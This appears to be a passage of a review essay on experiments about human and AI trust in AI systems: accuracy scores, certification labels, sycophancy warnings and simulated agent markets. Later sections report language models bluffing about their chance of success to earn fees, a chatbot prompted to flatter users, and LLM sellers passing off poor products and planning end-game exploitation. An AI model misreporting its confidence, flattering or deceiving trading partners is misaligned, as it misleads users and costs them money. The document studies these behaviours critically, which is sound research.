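The scores had a clear effect on which systems people picked. People picked bad systems about as often as chance would predict without scores, and far less often with them. Scores also raised their earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions in the best pool and 24 in the middle one, which is roughly one more correct answer in ten. In the worst pool, the estimated gain was 8 coins with a standard error of 7, so the true gain could easily be zero.

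In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, scores made up for nearly two thirds of the earnings lost when the number of bad systems doubled from three to six. Without scores, people earned 39 coins less per ten decisions in the middle pool, which had six bad systems, than in the best pool, which had three. With scores, people in the middle pool earned 14 coins less than people who chose without scores from the best pool. Erlei and colleagues conclude that scores made up for the doubling almost entirely, which is more favourable than their figures support.

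They also conclude that people used the scores less well as bad systems became more common. They report that the share of delegations going to bad systems was about as low as possible in the best pool, 15 percentage points above the minimum in the middle pool and 55 points above it in the worst. The last figure can't be right. Three of the four high-scoring systems in the worst pool were bad, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would pick a bad system 75% of the time, and adding 55 points would bring the share to 130%.

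The paper may have used the wrong benchmark. In the middle and worst pools, high-scoring bad systems made up 20% and 30% of all ten systems. If the paper used those shares as its benchmarks, people picked bad systems about 35% and 85% of the time. The paper's regressions point to similar rates, roughly 37% and 80%. The lowest achievable expected rates were 33% and 75%, so on this reading people used the scores fairly well in both pools.

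The earnings fit this too. Given how rarely people delegated in the worst pool, perfect use of the scores would have raised their earnings by only about 11 coins per ten decisions, close to the 8 they gained. They also looked at more systems there than in the other pools, so they hadn't given up searching. The main problem seems to have been that a high score meant little in that pool.

People did not reconsider whether to delegate at all. In the middle pool, the scores turned delegation from a loss of 3 coins into a gain of 3, but people delegated no more than before. In the worst pool, they should have concluded that even a high scorer was not worth delegating to. Information about individual systems can therefore help people choose between them while barely changing whether people rely on any of them.

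### Knowing which system is good was not enough

The 30 people with full information could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, about the same rate as people who chose blindly from the pool with seven good systems.

People given the information earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who faced the same pool without any. But over all thirty decisions they earned 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected from delegating every time. They delegated all ten decisions in only 29% of blocks. The earnings imply that they were right on only a little over half of the decisions they kept, although people might reasonably keep a decision when they feel sure of the answer.

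Risk aversion, which Erlei and colleagues mention as a possible reason, doesn't fit because a 90% chance of 30 coins is better than a 55% chance of 30 coins however much someone dislikes risk. People's stated willingness to take risks also did not predict how often they delegated. Overconfidence and a wish to stay in control are more plausible, but the overconfidence would have to be large. Someone trying to earn more would have reason to keep a decision only if they expected to be right more than 90% of the time, and these participants saw their mistakes after every decision.

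Another possible explanation is a general dislike of algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) notes that people may think algorithms are less able, or may dislike choosing one even when they think it is just as able. In its preregistered experiment, participants rated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This is evidence against a broad prejudice, though rating an answer is different from delegating a decision.

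The effort of searching may also explain this result. Only one system in ten was good, the pool changed after every decision, and the ratings appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over a system. Someone checking the systems one by one would need to look at 5.5 on average to find the good one, for an expected gain of about three and a half cents. Some people may have decided that this wasn't worth the effort. A group with full information about the pool with seven good systems would have helped to test this, since finding a good one there takes fewer than one and a half looks on average. The experiment had no such group, so the 57.7% shouldn't be read as a measure of how far people distrust AI systems that they know to be good.

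### Judging an algorithm by using it

Participants in the market experiment found out immediately whether each answer was right, but users often don't and have to judge a system by its output. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,263 participants could not verify an algorithm's quality even after using it repeatedly.

Participants guessed how many dots were in an image, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. They did this sixteen times, with images containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up the average. All three areas were at the edges, where the dots were sparser, so its estimates were much too low.

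One group got no help in judging the algorithm. A second saw an explanation of how it worked, including the areas it had sampled. A third learned the correct number after each round, and a fourth got both the explanation and the correct numbers. The table gives the average distances as factors, so a factor of 2 means a guess was half or double the number it is compared with.

| Help given | Distance of final guess from the advice | Distance of final guess from the truth |
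|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Correct answer after each round | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, which suggests that many of them noticed something was wrong. Seeing the correct answers improved people's guesses, but the explanation didn't, perhaps because they had no better information to use. The explanation may even have made guesses worse, though part of that result comes from some very low guesses, including zeros.

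On average, the group without help moved towards the advice in all sixteen rounds and never learned to avoid it. Some participants were fooled, and one wrote afterwards that the algorithm seemed to be overestimating. But in fourteen of the sixteen rounds, the bad advice was still closer to the truth than the average participant's first guess, so most people with no other information would have done better by giving it some weight than by ignoring it. People whose first guess lay between the advice and the truth became less accurate by moving towards the advice, but they couldn't have known this was their situation.

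*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revised version of the paper, is more cautious. It moves the argument about unverifiable quality to an appendix and says that such results depend heavily on the task. It also points out that, besides exposing a bad algorithm, the correct answer shows people how good their own guesses are and gives them a starting point for the next image. Someone who knows that the last image had 2,000 dots can guess the next one fairly well without having learned anything about the algorithm.

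The revised version adds a group of 302 people who received advice of varying quality. In every other round, the dots were spread evenly, so sampling from the edges worked well. These people had both the explanation and the correct answers, and their final guesses were closer to the advice in the rounds where it was accurate. Biermann and colleagues take this as some evidence that people can tell when to rely on an algorithm. Good advice on one kind of image did not make people follow bad advice on the other kind more closely.

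A weakness in the measure makes this result less encouraging for anyone choosing from a mixed pool. When the advice is accurate, people who guess well will end up close to it even if they ignore it. The result also concerns a difference that people could see in the image and that someone had explained to them. People choosing between two AI agents with similar descriptions have no such clue.

Keeping the final say doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. *Better Decisions with Good Advice from Humans or Algorithms?*, by Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment on business advice. People given bad advice made worse decisions than people given none, even though they gave their own opinions too much weight compared with the advice. A user who treats an AI system as one opinion among several may therefore still be worse off for having consulted it.

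### Low stakes and simulated systems

The differences between groups in these experiments are more reliable than the absolute levels. Erlei and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the scores very probably caused the better choices. The 60% delegation rate in the best pool could easily change with a different task, reward or screen layout.

The results are much harder to extend to dangerous systems. In the market experiment, a bad system lost people about as much as a good one gained them, which is why the break-even share was near one half. The bicycle seller who could lose 990 to gain 10 needs a pool that is 99% trustworthy, so she has to be able to tell a 97% share from a 99% share. Experience is a poor guide to that difference. About 40% of people who pick a system at random thirty times will never meet a bad one if 97% of the pool is good, and 74% will never meet one if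 99% is good. An experiment of thirty decisions can hardly show whether people notice the difference, because many of them would meet only good systems.

People might be more careful with their savings than with ten cents. If so, the experiment overstates how readily they would use a bad pool when the stakes are higher, and perhaps understates how reluctant they would be to use a good one. But its participants were also unusually well prepared, because they had to answer every question about the instructions correctly before starting. Ordinary app store users take no such test. Erlei and colleagues add that people under time pressure may pay less attention to signs of quality.

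The bad systems were also easy to identify, because they were wrong most of the time on every kind of task and participants saw each error at once. A dangerous agent's failures, by contrast, may be rare or never discovered. The simulated systems also had no brand or conversation that could persuade participants to choose them, only a name and, in some groups, a score. Erlei and colleagues expect that qualities such as safety and robustness would be harder to communicate than accuracy, and that users might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure.

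Participants could not check an answer before accepting it, so the experiment leaves out the monitoring that the models of users and developers depend on. Good systems also didn't leave the pool when people stopped using them, and bad ones didn't multiply when people kept delegating. To test whether adverse selection empties such a market, experimenters would need to have other participants act as suppliers and pay more to offer a good system than a bad one.

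## How people respond to AI certificates and labels

In the market experiment, people could see how often each AI system had been right. A certificate usually contains less information, recording only that an organisation examined the system and found that it met certain requirements. Certificates benefit users only if they raise trust in the systems that deserve it more than in the others, but researchers have mostly studied whether certificates raise trust at all.

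Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) describe *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* as the first study to show that such labels can work for ordinary users. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services. A company that wants the label requests an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

The survey had 302 participants, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, then learned about the label and rated both again as if the systems had received it.

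| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label increased trust more when the stakes were higher, but people still trusted labelled systems with high-stakes decisions less than unlabelled systems with low-stakes ones.

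These increases are probably larger than the label's real effect. Everyone saw the label, so no group rated the systems twice without it. Between the two ratings, participants also answered whether they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI system with a label, and 71% said yes. Those participants would have looked inconsistent if they had then given the same rating as before.

Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that the label did not measure accuracy and could therefore encourage "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 understood security as the label defined it, but only two understood fair user interaction as the label did. A bicycle-selling agent could have such a label and still accept a forged payment confirmation.

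### Two experiments with opposite results

Later studies avoided the before-and-after problem by showing different versions to different people. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined using a fictional AI system and rated it on seven-point scales. In the first two, the system screened job applications.

A simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use it by 1.10 points in the first experiment, which recruited 128 people through social media and direct messages. In the second experiment, with 232 people, the same label raised them by 2.06 and 2.21 points. The procedure does not explain why the effect was about twice as large. A longer label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust in competence by another 0.55 points.

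The third experiment is more informative because it had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the UK population. Average trust in a system's competence was 5.06 with the longer label and 4.27 without it, while intention to use the system was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. The effects were similar for high-stakes systems and for ones that recommended music. However, the researchers told the comparison group that their system had not received a certificate. Part of the difference may therefore come from people rating a system lower because they knew it lacked a certificate, rather than from the label raising their ratings.

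Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found almost no effect in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. One group's adviser was an AI program with no information about quality checks. A second group's program had a certificate from TÜV, an agency Germans know from car inspections. A third group's program had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. A fourth group had a human adviser.

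| | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human adviser | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance, but the sums varied so much that a useful effect on investment can't be ruled out. Formal verification could plausibly have changed the average investment by anywhere from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000. The proof made people feel they understood the program better, but it didn't make them trust it more.

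The results may conflict because participants read different explanations alongside the label. Participants in the British experiment read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. The German participants read that TÜV had checked the program's standards and processes, but also that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Stating a certificate's limits may remove much of its appeal. Tausch and colleagues mention another explanation from earlier research, that labels raise trust only up to a certain level. That fits less well here, because participants who saw no label started just above the middle of the trust scale in both experiments.

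Investment results affected trust more than quality checks did. Half of the German participants later read that their investment had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. The two groups' trust ratings then differed substantially. Some change was reasonable because the story attributed the result partly to the adviser's strategy, but it also mentioned the market, which no adviser controls.

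A certificate might also make later disappointment worse. According to a research summary written by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, users lose more trust when a certified system performs unreliably than when an uncertified one does, because it violates their expectations more. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible. If it is right, certifying systems that don't deserve it would also make people trust deserved certificates less.

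These findings do not show whether the labels made people's trust more accurate. The systems were fictional, so no trust rating could be too high or too low. People in the British experiment trusted a label designed for the study and could not tell whether its test was strict. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, their trust was unwarranted, because it would have been the same if the certifier had approved everything. The market experiment, where accuracy scores led people to better systems, comes closer to answering the question, but those scores described performance directly.

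### The certifier matters more than the seal

Most users can't estimate how often bad systems pass a test, so they may judge the organisation behind it instead. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants also wanted formal verification more than any other seal, although they understood it least.

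In the Swiss survey, 49% of the answers about who should award a label named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed more. One thought users should certify AI systems democratically, while another wanted a central body "such that not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

Relying on the certifier's reputation is sensible if people can recognise a genuine certificate, but many seem unable to. *Britain's trust problem*, Amtivo's survey of 1,560 UK adults, reports that 31.9% said they recognised at least one of three trust marks the company had invented. Some 72% had never checked whether a mark was genuine or wouldn't know how to. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits from public concern about fake marks. The survey also covered trust marks in general rather than AI, and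 people who say they recognise a mark may not pay more for a product that carries it.

An unsafe developer can copy a certificate's logo for free. If users don't check, the copy attracts them as well as the genuine certificate would, and the certificate no longer meets Spence's condition that a signal must cost untrustworthy senders more than trustworthy ones. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of the CE mark, which some products carry without meeting European Union standards. Other organisations have responded by adding more quality labels, which confuse consumers. One Swiss interviewee said that organic food already had about 20 labels and that shoppers could hardly tell them apart.

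### What people infer from a missing label

Grossman argued that a sensible buyer assumes the worst about a seller who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Some players knew a number, which they could reveal or withhold, and they earned more when another player guessed high. They tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. The guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, so players with low numbers earned more by withholding them.

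Buyers may be lenient toward AI products that have no trustworthiness label. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, with or without a traffic-light label that graded the product's trustworthiness. Better grades increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth. Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade.

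If buyers are lenient about missing labels, makers of poor products could profit by leaving labels off. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-grade products, worth 20, 50 and 80 to a buyer, and a label costs the maker 10 per product. If buyers offer 50 for unlabelled products, only makers of high-grade products will pay for labels. The unlabelled products are then worth 35 on average, so buyers overpay by 15. If buyers offered 35 instead, makers of middle-grade products would also buy labels, because they would keep 40 after paying for them. Only low-grade products would then lack labels, and buyers would soon offer just 20 for them. As long as buyers offer 50, makers of middle-grade products have no reason to buy labels, so buyers can't tell which unlabelled products are low-grade.

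But a middle rating for an unlabelled product doesn't always mean that people have misread the missing label. In an earlier study with a similar method, Pfeuffer had people rate unlabelled products before they saw any labels. They had no reason to suspect that a maker was hiding a bad grade, so a guess near the middle was reasonable. For a real market, the relevant rating is the one people give an unlabelled product once they know that its maker could have had it graded.

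The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues comes closer to this, because each participant rated two systems. One group rated a certified system and then an uncertified one, while the other group rated two uncertified systems. Everyone knew that certificates existed and which systems lacked them. People who had seen a certified system first trusted the second system's competence less (3.92 compared with 4.21) and were less willing to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). The model of partial certification predicts this kind of loss for uncertified systems, including the good ones. Here the loss in trust was a little over a third of the difference in trust between certified and uncertified systems.

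The true effect may be larger. The researchers also say they randomised the order of the systems, but it is unclear when participants saw the certificate. If half the group rated the uncertified system before seeing any certificate, the effect on the other half must have been about twice the reported one.

It is impossible to say whether people reacted too strongly or too weakly, because they had no information about how many good systems could have got a certificate. They also read an explicit statement that the system was uncertified. An app store is unlikely to print one, and a user might not notice that a certificate was missing.

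An experiment with one certified system also cannot show what would happen if nearly every system had a certificate. Certified systems would benefit less from comparison with other systems, and users might stop noticing the label. The few uncertified systems could look much worse than they did in the experiment.

### When trust changes but decisions don't

A label can also warn people about a system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

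In one experiment, some participants saw no label on a chatbot, and others saw a banner stating only that it was AI. That banner had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings reduced trust, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. But people remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

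People can therefore say they distrust a chatbot and still be influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot but not their feeling that it understood and cared about them, which was about as strong with a warning as without one. Similarly, someone using an agent to sell a bicycle might agree that such agents make mistakes and still accept its advice about a buyer.

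The contrast between the effects on trust and on belief is less certain than the paper's title implies. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, not far short of the smallest effects on trust. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the warnings as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15, but for this belief, improvements of up to about 0.2 remain possible. They report no test of whether the effects on trust and on belief differ. The researchers measured influence through survey answers given straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether the participants later apologised.

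Every participant used the same flattering chatbot, so they all had reason to trust it a little less. A law requiring the warning on every chatbot could lower trust just as much in chatbots that don't flatter their users.

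## Experiments with AI agents as the trusting or trusted party

A user choosing an AI agent can ask it how likely it is to succeed, but an agent that earns money from every job has a reason to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem and then tests it on a language model.

In their game, a user has two tasks, each worth 1 to her if completed. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay an agent 0.1 to do it. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one only 20%. These are the experiment's values, and the theory allows others. The agent sees whether a task is easy and then reports high or low confidence. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic agents report whatever earns them more. The agent keeps its fee even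 if it fails, and the user sees how well it does only if she delegates.

### The trust index

Delegating an easy task gains the user 0.25 compared with doing it herself, and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45. She would therefore like to delegate only the easy ones. If strategic agents always report high confidence, a high report comes either from an easy task or from a bluff about a hard one. The trust index, Ψ, is the odds that it comes from an easy task. Before the user has seen the agent work, it is

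Ψ = q / ((1 − h)(1 − q)),

where q is the chance that the task is easy for the agent and h is the chance that the agent is honest. She should delegate after a high report if Ψ is at least 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. This is the earlier break-even rule, L/B, applied to reports instead of systems. It means that at least 64% of high reports must come from easy tasks.

| Chance that the agent is able | Chance that the task is easy | Chance of honesty needed |
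|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 80% |
| 30% | 38% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 62% | 9% |
| 90% | 74% | 0% |

On the last task, the user's response depends on where the index lies:

- **Distrust.** If Ψ is below 1.8, no report persuades her to delegate. If 40% of agents are honest and half are able, for example, she rejects them all, although half of their tasks would have been easy.
- **Conditional trust.** If Ψ is at least 1.8, she can delegate after a high report and refuse after a low one. Every strategic agent then reports high confidence.
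- **Blind trust.** In part of the conditional region, she may delegate whatever the agent reports. This requires agents that are very likely to be able but not too likely to be honest. Strategic agents then earn the same from either report and may report low confidence on easy tasks, so a low report no longer proves that a task is hard.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium on either task. If users expected every agent to report honestly, they would take a report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy, and would put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

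On the first task, a strategic agent must also consider whether the user will hire it again. If its reputation would survive a failure, it always bluffs. If the user would keep trusting it after a success but not after a failure, it bluffs every time only when the first fee counts for more than 46% of its total payoff, and otherwise it bluffs some of the time. A good reputation can therefore encourage bluffing, because the user would still trust the agent after a failure.

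The agent in this model pays nothing when it fails. A penalty of between about 0.12 and 0.67 for each failure on the last task would make bluffing unprofitable while leaving easy tasks worth taking. Like the bonds discussed earlier, the penalty would work only if users could prove that the agent had failed.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. They also told it what the user thought of it and how much each round's fee counted. They collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of these conditions.

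When the model had information that it would probably fail a task, it still reported high confidence 56% of the time. It reported low confidence on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. The theory predicts that a trusted agent always bluffs when the first fee counts most, but the model bluffed 72% of the time in that case.

It seems to have held back because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. The payoffs it wrote down implied a probability of 68% in cases where she was certain to delegate. When its own figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

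The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it its chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points in it. Only 3.5 points of the difference came from higher confidence. The other 6 came from an increase in wrong answers that the researchers couldn't explain. High confidence was also less informative in the game. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

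### What the bluffing costs users

Arghal and colleagues then calculated what a user would lose if agents bluffed at the measured rate. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, would lose an average of 68% of what she could have gained from honest agents, across pools in which between 10% and 90% of agents are honest.

However sceptical the user was, at least 71% of that loss would remain. A sceptical user can refuse to delegate, but she can't tell which high reports are bluffs, so she also gives up easy tasks that the agent would have done well. Even if she knew exactly how often agents bluffed, she would lose about 48% of the possible gains.

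If every agent is strategic, the naive user is worse off than with no agent unless more than 64% of agents are able. (The share of high reports that must come from easy tasks is also 64%, but this is a coincidence.) Even if all agents are able, she loses 36% of the possible gains.

These figures rest partly on assumptions. The researchers measured reports only on the first task and assumed that strategic agents always bluff on the second. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents. In a smaller test with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when they told it it was less able, so the loss figures are probably somewhat too high for pools with many less able agents.

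The experiment's prompt told the model that it was "STRATEGIC" and should maximise its payoff, and that strategic agents' reports need not be true. The result therefore shows how one model plays a self-interested agent, and doesn't establish that ordinary assistants bluff to their users. Arghal and colleagues argue that training a model to please people or keep them engaged could create similar incentives, but they didn't test this. The user in the experiment was also a mathematical rule that responded perfectly to the evidence, unlike real users.

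### Trust between agents

AI agents also have to decide how far to rely on each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust between language models as less frequent checking, the same definition Bashir and colleagues used in their model of users and developers.

In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each can solve one part. Each agent starts with four coins and can do nothing, volunteer a full password, or pay one coin to check another part. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random.

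Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave wrong answers. The others never saw those answers and had to infer mistakes from disagreements or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check a lot regardless of what their partners have done, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. A model has come to trust a reliable partner, in Chen's sense, if it checks that partner less than this baseline does.

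| Model | Checks per game without memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game | Share of checks aimed at the partner: baseline | Share after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
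| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models checked 58% to 85% less than their baselines. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether chance could explain the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

The models also reacted differently to a partner's failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at the partner that had failed. Chen concludes that the two Claude models became suspicious of the whole team. The averages support this for Opus, which aimed about half of its extra checks at agents that had never failed. They give less support for Sonnet, which checked no more after an early failure than with a perfect partner. Sonnet did check more when the partner failed twice after three good games, but it aimed most of the extra checks at that partner.

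Two failures in a row caused more lasting suspicion than two failures further apart. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at that partner in the games the partner answered correctly, compared with 24% when the failures came in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the timing mainly affected which agents the models checked. The agents carry a running summary of earlier games, and Chen suggests that two adjacent failures are easier to compress into a simple story.

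GPT-5.1 checked least when partners sometimes failed, and it earned the most in every version of the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least, and 99% of its deaths after such failures happened because nobody had volunteered a password. Chen concludes that it is not safe to require agents to check as much as possible. That conclusion depends heavily on the game's rules, which kill an agent whenever the team hesitates. Constant checking would do better where mistakes do much more harm than delays.

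The scripted partner also never tried to exploit the others' trust, whereas a malicious agent could behave well for a few games and cheat once the others had stopped checking. Chen ran the game series only five times per model with a reliable partner and ten times for each pattern of failures, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Language models in the regulation game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the users, developers and regulators from Alalawi and colleagues' model. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles. The prompt described the game and its payoffs, and each agent chose without talking to the others.

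The clearest comparison with the theory comes from the version in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. The table shows the main pattern in single-round games when unsafe AI harms users.

| | Enforcement costs 0.5 | Enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Users adopt safe AI | Developers make unsafe AI and users stay away |
| GPT-4o | Users adopt safe AI | Mostly the same, with more defection |
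| Mistral Large | Developers make unsafe AI and users stay away | The same |

Each model agreed with the theory in one column, but neither responded to the cost of enforcement as the theory predicts. At the higher cost, a GPT-4o regulator that enforced the rules against a compliant developer incurred a cost of 5 and gained only 4 from adoption. It could have avoided this loss by doing nothing.

The models also departed from the theory when users couldn't see the regulator's record. According to Buscemi and colleagues, the theory usually predicts that users in that case adopt unsafe, unregulated AI. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt, while regulators played by GPT-4o often enforced the rules. When enforcement was expensive, Mistral Large tended towards trust, safe development and enforcement, the opposite of what it did when trust depended on the record.

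GPT-4o's behavior came closer to the theory's predictions when it played ten rounds. The GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators cooperated at first, then less as the game went on. Mistral Large's agents cooperated less at first, but their cooperation recovered after a few rounds.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models mix the stated payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as public distrust of regulators, but the experiment can't separate this from simple mistakes in reasoning about payoffs. The results are therefore poor evidence about how people would respond to regulation. They are more relevant to organisations considering letting such models make regulatory decisions, which the researchers warn against.

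### Marketplaces with dishonest sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all run by language models. One dishonest operator controlled zero, three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, with each seller's rating. When a dishonest account's rating fell below 30%, the operator replaced it with a new account that started at 80%.

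With three dishonest accounts, the operator earned less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it earned between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers were also more cautious when there were nine, making about six offers per round instead of about ten. Like the people in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, they used a worse pool less but didn't abandon it.

Buyers could have chosen better by consistently using sellers' ratings, which were almost perfect for honest sellers and 40% to 50% for dishonest ones. When there were six dishonest accounts, buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash lost money overall.

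A few bad purchases are enough to cause such a loss. In the simulation, a car in the best condition is worth 50,000 to a buyer and a poor one is worth 5,000. A buyer who pays 45,000 for a car listed as being in the best condition gains 5,000 if the description is true and loses 40,000 if the car is poor, so she breaks even only if about 89% of such listings are honest.

Buyers did better with a more careful prompt, which told them to compare each price with the normal range for the advertised condition and to consider the seller's rating and their own past purchases. The operator's share of revenue fell by about 30%, and buyers nearly broke even while trading about as much as before. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

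*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sellers cheat less when they have to stake money on their claims. GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. The platform set prices so that a seller earned 4 from an honest sale of a good product, 1 from an honest sale of a poor one, and 6 from selling a poor product as good.

In one version, only ratings discouraged cheating. In the other, sellers could also stake 8 on a claim that a product was good. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the stake if the claim was false. With these payoffs, sellers earn less from false claims than from selling good products honestly if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

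| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

The share of deceptive sales fell from about 13% to 3%, and both sides did better. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers also found less cheating when sellers could stake money. But the stakes made little difference when the researchers added messages about a price war. Deceptive sales then averaged 8 per run with stakes and 10 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance over five runs.

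The researchers also asked sellers in the ratings-only version about their plans. Every seller's answers indicated a plan to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter. The actual share of deceptive sales was much lower, so asking agents about their plans is a poor way to measure how often they cheat.

Neither simulation tests the full process of adverse selection. In Karten and colleagues' market, the number of dishonest accounts was fixed and honest sellers could not leave. In Lei and colleagues' market, sellers could choose to cheat, but the platform's prices were fixed, so low average quality couldn't push prices down and drive good products out.

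### How much the prompt and the model matter

Arghal and colleagues repeated their first experiment with different prompts, keeping the model, payoffs and user beliefs the same. The share of hard tasks on which the model bluffed varied considerably across prompts.

| What the prompt added or asked for | Bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| A report, with an explanation of what the user could see | 86% |
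| The same, plus a statement that the user was rational | 83% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction of what the user would do | 71% |
| Instead of a prediction, reasoning about both this round and the next | 62% |
| Instead, the payoff it expected from each report in both rounds | 56% |

The 56% in their main result is therefore the lowest of these rates. Across their prompts, the naive user lost between 68% and 85% of the possible gains. If strategic agents bluffed on 86% of hard first tasks, the naive user would need about 71% of them to be able, rather than 64%, to break even.

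The prompt also affected which incentives the model responded to. When it only had to give a report, its bluffing rose with the weight of the first fee but not with the user's belief in its honesty. When it also had to predict the user's decision, its bluffing rose with the user's belief in its honesty but not with the weight of the first fee.

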